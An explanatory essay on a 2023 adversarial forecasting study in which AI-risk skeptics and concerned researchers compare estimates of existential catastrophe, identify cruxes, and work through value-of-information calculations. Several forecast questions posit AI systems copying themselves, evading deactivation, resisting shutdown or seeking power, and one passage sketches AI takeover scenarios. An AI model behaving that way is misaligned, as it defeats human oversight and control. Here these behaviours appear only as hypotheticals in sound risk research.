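Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people for April and May 2023. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. For the concerned group, the researchers looked for eleven people they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at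 Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Several of them also had good public forecasting records.

"Skeptical" is a relative term here. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another felt concerned too, and so put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when describing the other group.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which could happen in three ways:

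- humanity goes extinct;
- the world economy falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years;
- the population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years.

Either kind of collapse has to begin before 2100. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which includes permanent disempowerment.

The researchers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics had more to read because they started with a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Skeptics generally chose to spend more time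 on their forecasts, too.

Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Moderators started threads about the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator who asked follow-up questions. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

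### Could each side state the other's case?

In their written debate, Ngo had summarised Yudkowsky's position far more than Yudkowsky had summarised Ngo's. In the 2023 study, both sides had to summarise each other. The researchers used a final survey to ask everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared how participants described their opponents' arguments with how the opponents described their own.

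The lists mostly matched. The concerned group correctly reported that skeptics think many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thinks alignment is difficult, that progress is fast, that competition makes developers careless, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented. They also knew the *instrumental convergence* argument, that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

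Skeptics also argued that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for sufficiently dangerous ones. The concerned group's summary lists neither as a separate point, although the researchers later identified AI systems' goals and the time they will take to far surpass humans as major sources of the disagreement. The concerned participants may have understood both arguments but left them out because the survey asked for the best ones and they found these weak.

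The skeptics' summary also leaves out an argument, as Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, pointed out in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the institute's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum. No skeptic mentioned the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. This is Soares's argument for starting from survival instead of catastrophe. However, the quotation supporting it is only three words from one participant, so most of the concerned group may not have stressed it either.

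Skeptics were more likely than the concerned group to list caution as a strong argument for concern, on the grounds that people should prepare for an extremely dangerous outcome even if it is unlikely. Someone can accept this argument completely without changing their probability of that outcome, because the argument is about what to do.

Relations between the groups were mostly good. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still thought their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding explains the gap, but add that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The survey can't support conclusions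 much stronger than that. A student can accurately list the arguments for free will without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and Yudkowsky's complaint in 2021 was about people who knew his argument only in words.

### How far the estimates moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
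| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to about 20. In log odds, it shrank by only 8%. The skeptics did not clearly move towards the other side, since their median rose while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

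The concerned group moved more consistently. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and by the end of the study the leaders of the main AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a large shift in public opinion made a slowdown in AI research look more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

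A third participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had been largely missing from their original reasoning. The project may have prompted that thought, so the effects of news and argument are hard to separate. Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no explanation. The last had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that fell outside the study's definition of catastrophe, so may have been as worried as before.

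The researchers had no comparison group of people who followed the news for the same two months without joining the discussions. If such a group had also dropped from 25% to 20%, the arguments would have contributed nothing to the change. Each side also had only eleven people, so the median was the sixth-highest forecast, and one person in the middle could shift it.

Some members of the two groups were closer to agreement than the medians suggest. The most worried skeptic started at 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 4%. By the end they were at 2% and 2.4%. Forecasts varied more than this within each group. The concerned participants' final estimates differed by as much as a factor of 23, and the skeptics' by a factor of 20,000.

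### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, by accident or through misuse; the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30% that at least one of these would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%.

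The two groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The skeptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

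Skeptics therefore expect a gap of roughly 350 years or more between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that is in charge. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that people would long remain the only ones able to do some tasks. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the gap only partly explained and wish they had asked more directly about superintelligence.

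The thousand-year figures cover both a longer period and milder outcomes, and it is unclear how much each change contributes. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over two percentage points would fall before 2100. Their median for an existential catastrophe by then is 0.12%, so they must expect most of the harm to be less severe or to come later. In a separate question, the researchers changed only the severity, asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics' 1% is about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe but still far below 30%, which suggests that timing matters a great deal.

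The agreement is also weak evidence of a shared view, because nobody has a record of forecasting so far ahead. Questions in one large forecasting competition with superforecasters stayed open for 214 days on average, and a thousand years is about 1,700 times as long. One concerned participant described their forecast for the main question as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a skeptic called long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable. The medians of 30% and 40% may reflect similar beliefs about the distant future, or only a tendency to pick numbers somewhat below 50% when people have no idea.

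### How fast the world changes

The best shared crux the researchers found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, though they had hoped that disagreements about the next few years would explain much of it. They concluded that the two groups differed more in how they thought about the future in general.

Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity improbable. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. On that view, humanity's prospects are bad once AI is much more capable than people. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2008, and after two months of moderated discussion the participants had no better way to choose between such starting points.

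The two groups also disagreed about how much to trust arguments with several steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, while the skeptics doubted that they help predict the future. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament, questioned in the comments whether this difference extends beyond AI. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only about AI, so they could not test this, and they list it as a question for future research.

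Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the skeptical group, thought the difference might come from the positions people were defending. No technology has yet wiped out humanity, very deadly technologies have never been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has ever run without people. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but someone who expects a break with it has to explain why, and that explanation will have several steps whatever kind of argument the person prefers.

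Mathers accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and a position that needs one is less likely to be true however well its defenders argue. He is more persuaded by the much shorter argument that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up in control. The history of empires gives this argument some support, though he called the comparison weak because people get to design the new agents. The number of steps in an argument also depends on which outcome a person treats as normal, as Soares's list shows. Someone who expects AI to far surpass humans within decades could ask the skeptics for their own long argument for why everything would still turn out well.

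### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, objected that the study measured the wrong outcome. He expects that if AI takes over, the economy will probably grow enormously and the AI systems or people in power will keep some humans alive. Neither counts as a catastrophe under the study's definition. He estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential risk he sees from AI takeover.

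In one of Greenblatt's examples, AI systems seize power by force and kill hundreds of millions of people or more, but leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. If the economy is large enough, even that share could support a huge population. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually own almost everything without killing anyone. Greenblatt acknowledges that people may disagree about how bad the second case is, but he counts both as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of its long-term future.

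Josh Rosenberg replied that the researchers had wanted a broader definition but could not find one that would let observers agree on whether the outcome had occurred. Their advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. He also pointed to the question about the death of 60% of humanity, where the gap remained large. That is a good answer to the worry that the groups disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, but it does not address Greenblatt's second example, in which nobody has to die.

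Greenblatt also found the dates for AI displacing humans hard to interpret. It is unclear whether displacement would include people freely choosing to follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, or gradually merging with AI. Rosenberg agreed that the question was highly imperfect, but still thought a difference of 405 years shows that the two groups picture the future very differently.

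A broader definition would probably raise both groups' estimates, but nobody knows by how much. If the skeptics think a loss of control without mass death is fairly likely, the gap would narrow in log odds. If they think AI will stay under human control for centuries, as their answer of 2450 suggests, the concerned group's estimate could rise more than theirs, widening the gap. The study is therefore good evidence about disagreement over mass death and collapse, but much weaker evidence about the permanent loss of human power that Carlsmith and Greenblatt have in mind.

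### Is it a bad sign for an argument if it persuades nobody?

Mathers thought the result should worry the concerned group. If careful people with no particular reason to be biased spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, he wrote, the argument is probably not strong enough to support high confidence. He would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all risen to 1% or 2%, though that is still far below 20%. He also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

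Lawsen objected that the researchers had picked these skeptics because they gave AI risk a low probability. Such people are much harder to convince than superforecasters picked at random, so their continued doubt is weaker evidence against the argument. He added that the superforecasters had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had track records that were at least as good.

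Sanders thought the result was still somewhat informative, because the skeptics could have started low and then risen by a few points as they found holes in their earlier thinking, but they didn't. Mathers replied to Lawsen that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were close to a random sample and had not changed their estimates either.

The tournament included superforecasters with a range of views but gave them limited contact with people who could make the case for concern, while the follow-up gave people far more contact but selected them for their disagreement. Together, the studies make it unlikely that a better explanation of the existing arguments would raise most superforecasters' estimates to 20%. A fairer test would give superforecasters with a range of views the 80 hours that the skeptics spent in 2023, and give the concerned side as much time with the case against their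 view.

If failing to persuade capable opponents counts against an argument, as Mathers reasons, it counts against the skeptics' arguments too. Excellent forecasters explained to the concerned participants that killing everyone is hard and that theories without examples tend to fail, but the concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20%. The skeptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project, though, so their resistance to persuasion is slightly stronger evidence than the concerned group's.

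Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. These scholars had usually run studies together, so they had new results to react to. The participants in 2023 could not run an experiment on whether AI will end humanity, so they could only try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

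## Which future events would change each side's mind?

### From 250 ideas to forecasting questions

During the 2023 study, researchers and participants came up with about 250 events that might serve as cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers picked about 11 of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers then developed the best ideas into four more detailed questions, which took about an hour each. One of the four was about economic growth up to 2070, but all the other questions would have an answer by 2030.

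Three probabilities show how much an event matters to someone: the chance that it happens, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does, and the chance of a catastrophe if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the first two and calculated the third. They could do this because a consistent person's overall estimate is a weighted average:

overall estimate = (chance of event × estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event × estimate if it does not)

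In one example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They give an event a 20% chance and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened. That case contributes 0.2 × 6.2, or 1.24, of the 25 percentage points. The other 23.76 must come from the 80% of cases in which the event doesn't happen, so the person's estimate would rise to 23.76/0.8, or 29.7%, in those cases. In the other example, a skeptic at 1% also gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these average to 1.002%, which matches the starting estimate apart from rounding.

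Calculating the third number saves participants time, but it also makes the average come out right even when their answers are careless. If someone misjudges how alarming an event would be, the third number changes to offset the error.

### How much would one person learn?

*Value of information* is how much someone expects to learn about the main question by finding out whether an event happened. It is high if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and knowing whether it happened would change the person's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it with logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

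The published figures fit a calculation based on *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. For someone who gives catastrophe a probability p, entropy is:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

It is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest at 50%. If c is the chance of the event, p₁ the estimate if it happens and p₀ the estimate if it does not, then:

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

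This is the fall in uncertainty that the person expects. It can't exceed H(p), the person's current uncertainty, because finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would reduce that uncertainty to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues give this maximum as about 0.24 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, which are the values of H(p) with base-10 logarithms. The table applies the formula to the two examples.

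| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum possible | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Share of maximum | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The skeptic's question removes a larger share of the skeptic's uncertainty, but the skeptic has much less uncertainty to begin with. In absolute terms, the concerned person learns more than five times as much.

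Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match what participants could learn from their own best question. The median score on that question was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking each person's highest score from dozens of quick answers also picks out some mistakes. No single question resolving by 2030 scored as high across a whole group. The best had a median of 2.43% for the concerned group and 1.15% for the skeptics. The question about economic growth up to 2070 reached 8.93% for the concerned group but 0.02% for the skeptics.

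### The limit on expecting to be convinced

Someone with a very low estimate cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% saw a 20% chance of being at 1% or higher by 2030. Those cases alone would bring the average of the skeptic's possible 2030 estimates to at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, but that average should equal the current 0.1%. The chance can be at most 10%, and it can be that high only if the skeptic would drop to zero in all other cases. Likewise, a skeptic at 0.1% can see at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's final median of 20%.

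The concerned group can consistently assign a much higher chance to being reassured. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% can think there is nearly a 75% chance that their estimate will fall close to zero, as long as they would become almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases.

This limits only what skeptics can expect. If they are wrong about AI, they may see evidence they had thought very unlikely, which should change their estimates a lot.

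### How much would two people's disagreement shrink?

*Value of discrimination* is how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. They ask how much Alice would gain by switching to Bob's estimate if Bob is right, and how much Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if she is right. If a and b are their probabilities, the two gains add up to:

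D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

Disagreement on this measure is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so both scales count. The value of the question is the expected fall in D:

value of discrimination = D now − [c × D if the event happens + (1 − c) × D if it does not]

Two people often give the event different probabilities, so c is the midpoint between them in log odds. A question with a positive value is a *convergent crux*, and one with a negative value is a *divergent crux*, which would leave the two people further apart on average.

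In an example of a nearly perfect convergent crux, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and both would lower them to below 1% if it did not. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance, while Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, because they agree about how either outcome would affect the risk.

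Jhrosenberg and colleagues argue that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, since one question would settle nearly all of their large disagreement. The 2023 participants had no such question because they disagreed about both whether the events would happen and what those events would mean.

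### An evaluator's finding of dangerous capabilities

The study's best convergent crux involved ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. Participants forecast whether, by the end of 2030, it or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to deactivate them "in the wild".

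The eleven people on each side formed 121 possible pairs. This crux was the best convergent one resolving by 2030 for 49 of those pairs, counting both the quick and the detailed version. The runner-up, about AI that creates and deploys new AI software by itself, was best for seven.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the middle-ranked pair, a skeptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

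| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, so the compromise is about 22%. With that weighting, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get an expected gap of 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the gap would narrow by about one point.

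Even that depends on who is right about how likely the finding is. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, Yael's two possible estimates average back to 22.9%, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes from Yael thinking a bad sign is more likely than Blake does. Jhrosenberg and colleagues are exploring a measure they call "counterpart credences", which would show how far each group can expect to move if the other is right about how likely an event is.

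Both Blake and Yael would become more worried after a finding and less worried without one, but Yael would move much further. Both think a finding is unlikely, so most of their expected convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. The group medians show a similar pattern. Without a finding, the concerned group's estimate would be 22.78%. A finding would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. If it happened, the concerned group's estimate would be 25%, still 24 percentage points above the skeptics', although the gap in log odds would be about 40% smaller than at the start of the study.

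One skeptic doubted that finding the three abilities in models would mean much, because the models might only barely have them and would have no particular reason to harm anyone, and people would respond by working harder on safeguards. The concerned participants were divided. One would have added ten points to their estimate because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Another would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. Others thought the two effects might cancel out. Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants agreed such a finding would be bad news, but these comments suggest less agreement. Learning whether models have the abilities would not change the disagreement within many of the 121 pairs, and would widen it within a few.

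### Good news that only one side expects

The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. The five were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, most of whom took part in the written debates of 2021.

Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would move to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it did not. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and would not move either way. Both consider the good news unlikely, so their expected gap mostly reflects the case in which it does not come and Riley becomes more worried. The gap is therefore expected to grow from 30 points to about 33.

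Similarly, all members of the concerned group would have been less worried if governments implemented a set of AI policies. The group's median estimate of the chance of this was 65%, while the skeptics gave it only 15%. If the skeptics are right and governments don't implement the policies, most concerned participants will be disappointed, and their risk estimates will move further from the skeptics'.

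### Why each side's best questions differed

Some of the median answers show how differently the groups reacted to the same events. Each chance of catastrophe in the table is the chance given that the event has happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
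| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
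| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

Apart from the question about war, the concerned group's most informative questions resolving by 2030 were about alignment: whether researchers become less worried, whether they find a solution, and whether AI systems develop dangerous abilities. The most informative questions for the skeptics were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. This fits the skeptics' arguments. For example, if they think AI is unlikely to cause extinction because killing everyone is hard, new lethal technology matters because it could make that easier.

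A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Research that answers one side's main questions may therefore do little to change the other side's estimates. A funder who wants to reduce the disagreement would need to look for questions that matter to both groups, and the study found few.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including some that people often discuss. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, or thought 4% wouldn't be very surprising. Another was whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Such questions can still matter for other reasons, such as jobs or public safety, even if the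 answers wouldn't change anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

### Rare events with large effects

An event that people consider very unlikely has a low value of information, even if it would change someone's mind completely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also list "red flags", events that would make a group much more worried, and "green flags", events that would make it less worried.

The skeptics' biggest red flag was a pair of events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. This would raise their median from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they thought it so unlikely that its value of information was almost zero. They would also raise their estimate to at least 1% if AI autonomously influenced the result of a democratic election. Their green flags mostly involved AI development slowing down, because many expected powerful AI eventually but thought 2100 was too soon for it to threaten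 humanity. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, their median would halve to 0.05%.

A war between major powers was a red flag for the concerned group. One of its green flags was a language model that never describes violence, whatever the user types, and still performs well at other tasks. This would lower the group's median to 8%, but it counts only if there are also strong theoretical reasons to trust the model. Several participants said this condition was why they would be reassured, because they would take it as a sign that researchers had made real progress in understanding how such models work.

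The best cruxes, which are questions with a high value of information, help people decide what to research now. Anyone deciding in advance when to sound an alarm should also know the red and green flags, which are improbable events that would change people's minds.

### Waiting for peers to change their minds

Each group's best question resolving by 2030 was about the views of people like themselves. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates.

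Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may defer to peers because they trust their judgment or don't want to be the odd one out. Or they may assume that careful people who have changed their minds by 2030 must have learned something surprising. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely, but they did not test it.

Why people would follow their peers affects what would bring the sides together. If they treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information, the crux is whatever the peer learned, and the question about peers only stands in for evidence that nobody can name yet. If they are deferring, each person may be waiting for the others, and a group could keep its old estimate long after many members have private doubts. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants how much they would change their own estimates if their peers' estimates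 changed but all the evidence behind the change was already public. Someone who would still change their estimate just as much is mainly relying on their peers' judgment.

The groups also responded differently to each other's experts. Nine skeptics answered the question about alignment researchers changing their minds. Seven would not have changed their own estimates, and the other two would have become less worried. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would have learned something from superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than from alignment researchers doing so.

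Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust people similar to themselves much more. That is plausible, but the two questions are hard to compare because the superforecasters would have to raise their estimate from about 0.4% to at least 5%, more than twelvefold, while the alignment researchers would only have to halve theirs. A skeptic might ignore the researchers' change because it is much smaller and in a direction the skeptic already agrees with.

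### Conditional trees

The researchers never asked participants in the 2023 study about combinations of events. Twenty questions that each close 5% of the gap wouldn't necessarily close all of it together, because many of the events are related. Jhrosenberg and colleagues give the example that evaluators are more likely to find signs of power-seeking in a world where AI can also write and deploy new AI systems. Someone who knows that one of these has happened may learn little from the other, or may find the two together far more alarming than either alone.

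The Forecasting Research Institute partly filled this gap with another project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's estimate and splits at each future event into a branch where the event happens and one where it doesn't. Each branch ends in a revised estimate. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They each estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events at several dates before then that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

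Eight superforecasters from the 2023 study spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then selected a smaller set for longer forecasts and compared it with popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. On average, the interview questions that resolved by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions. Those resolving between 2050 and 2070 were eleven times as informative, but with so few participants this could have been chance.

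The comparison supports the interview method, but the exact ratio means little. The best 2030 question was whether AI systems would keep many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, or getting online. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but without one person's score of 25%, the average would be about 0.5%. That is still higher than the 0.28% for the best popular question, though the platforms' questions weren't chosen to be informative about extinction.

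Seven superforecasters also estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of four events:

- AI systems prevent many people from voting, moving freely or using their money.
- Experts conclude that someone could soon make a pathogen capable of causing extinction at fairly low cost.
- Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it is seeking power.
- AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again.

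If none of the four disasters or serious warnings happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would fall from 0.94% to about 0.3%. If all four happened, it would rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%, which is still below the 16.8% average that the concerned experts in the same project gave at the start. The researchers asked only superforecasters about combinations of events, so it is unclear how far apart the two groups would be after the same four events.

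The project's results also suggest that 2030 may be too early to settle much for the concerned side. Its eleven concerned experts learned an average of 0.63% of the maximum from questions resolving by 2030, compared with 5.9% from later ones. The difference was small for the superforecasters.

People were also poor at guessing what would change someone else's mind. Before surveying the experts, the researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to pick the best questions for them. For 2030, the experts' own rankings were nearly the reverse. Their second choice was a question about AI systems buying goods and services by themselves, which the researchers had picked at random from the lower half of the list. Only four to six experts answered each question, so some of this may be chance, but it is still a good reason to ask opponents directly what would change their minds.

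In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute has since invited the public to forecast four of the most informative events and say how each would change their estimate of extinction risk.

### One question, several possible events

Alex Lawsen suggested that the 2023 cruxes also looked weak because people may imagine very different events when they read the same question. When asked "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who expects AI to be dangerous may think of a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may think of a laboratory demonstration that only technically counts.

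Suppose a skeptic would raise their estimate to 30% after the alarming version and stay at 0.1% after the harmless one. If they think only 3% of positive answers would be the alarming kind, their estimate after a positive answer is 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 0.1%, or about 1%. A concerned person might react to each version in the same way but give a much higher figure because they expect the alarming one. The two would disagree only about which version to expect, but their figures would make it look as if they disagreed about what the event means. Once they saw which version had happened, they might agree far more than their forecasts suggest.

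The same event can also lead people to opposite conclusions. Participants in 2023 estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought AI able to produce so much growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that if people were getting that much useful work out of AI, they had probably learned to control it.

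In the conditional trees project, the concerned experts would have been more worried if there was no aligned AGI by 2070, while the superforecasters would have been slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have assumed that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

Part of the difficulty is that participants estimated how worried they would be in a world where the event had happened, not how the event itself would affect the risk. For example, someone may expect governments to pass strict AI laws only after something has gone badly wrong. That person could be more worried in a world with such laws, even if they think the laws themselves would help.

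More precise wording would prevent some of these misunderstandings, but it would not help two people who divide the problem up differently. The online essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* identifies this as a common cause of disagreement. It suggests using the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities, as Carlsmith's reviewers did with his six premises.

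## What happened when predictions came due?

Most of the events in the 2023 study have until 2030 to happen, but some earlier forecasts about AI have already resolved. The best known are about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability that AI would do well at the IMO by 2025.

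### The search for a disagreement

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become dangerous, but they struggled to find an earlier event about which their expectations differed. Yudkowsky suggested several that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years or less at some point before the world ends, and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger.

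Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which the economy grows by more than 10%. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction too. Christiano reports in the post that they found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

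The remaining prediction concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build an AI that wins a gold medal. He then noticed that the rules require the AI to be open source before the first day of the olympiad, so he limited his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, revised his guesses substantially, and gave two figures. He published both men's forecasts in February 2022.

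| An AI built before the contest, in any year from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores enough for a gold medal within the time limits | 8% | 16% | yes, in 2025 |
| solves the hardest problem within the time limits | 4% | no figure | no |

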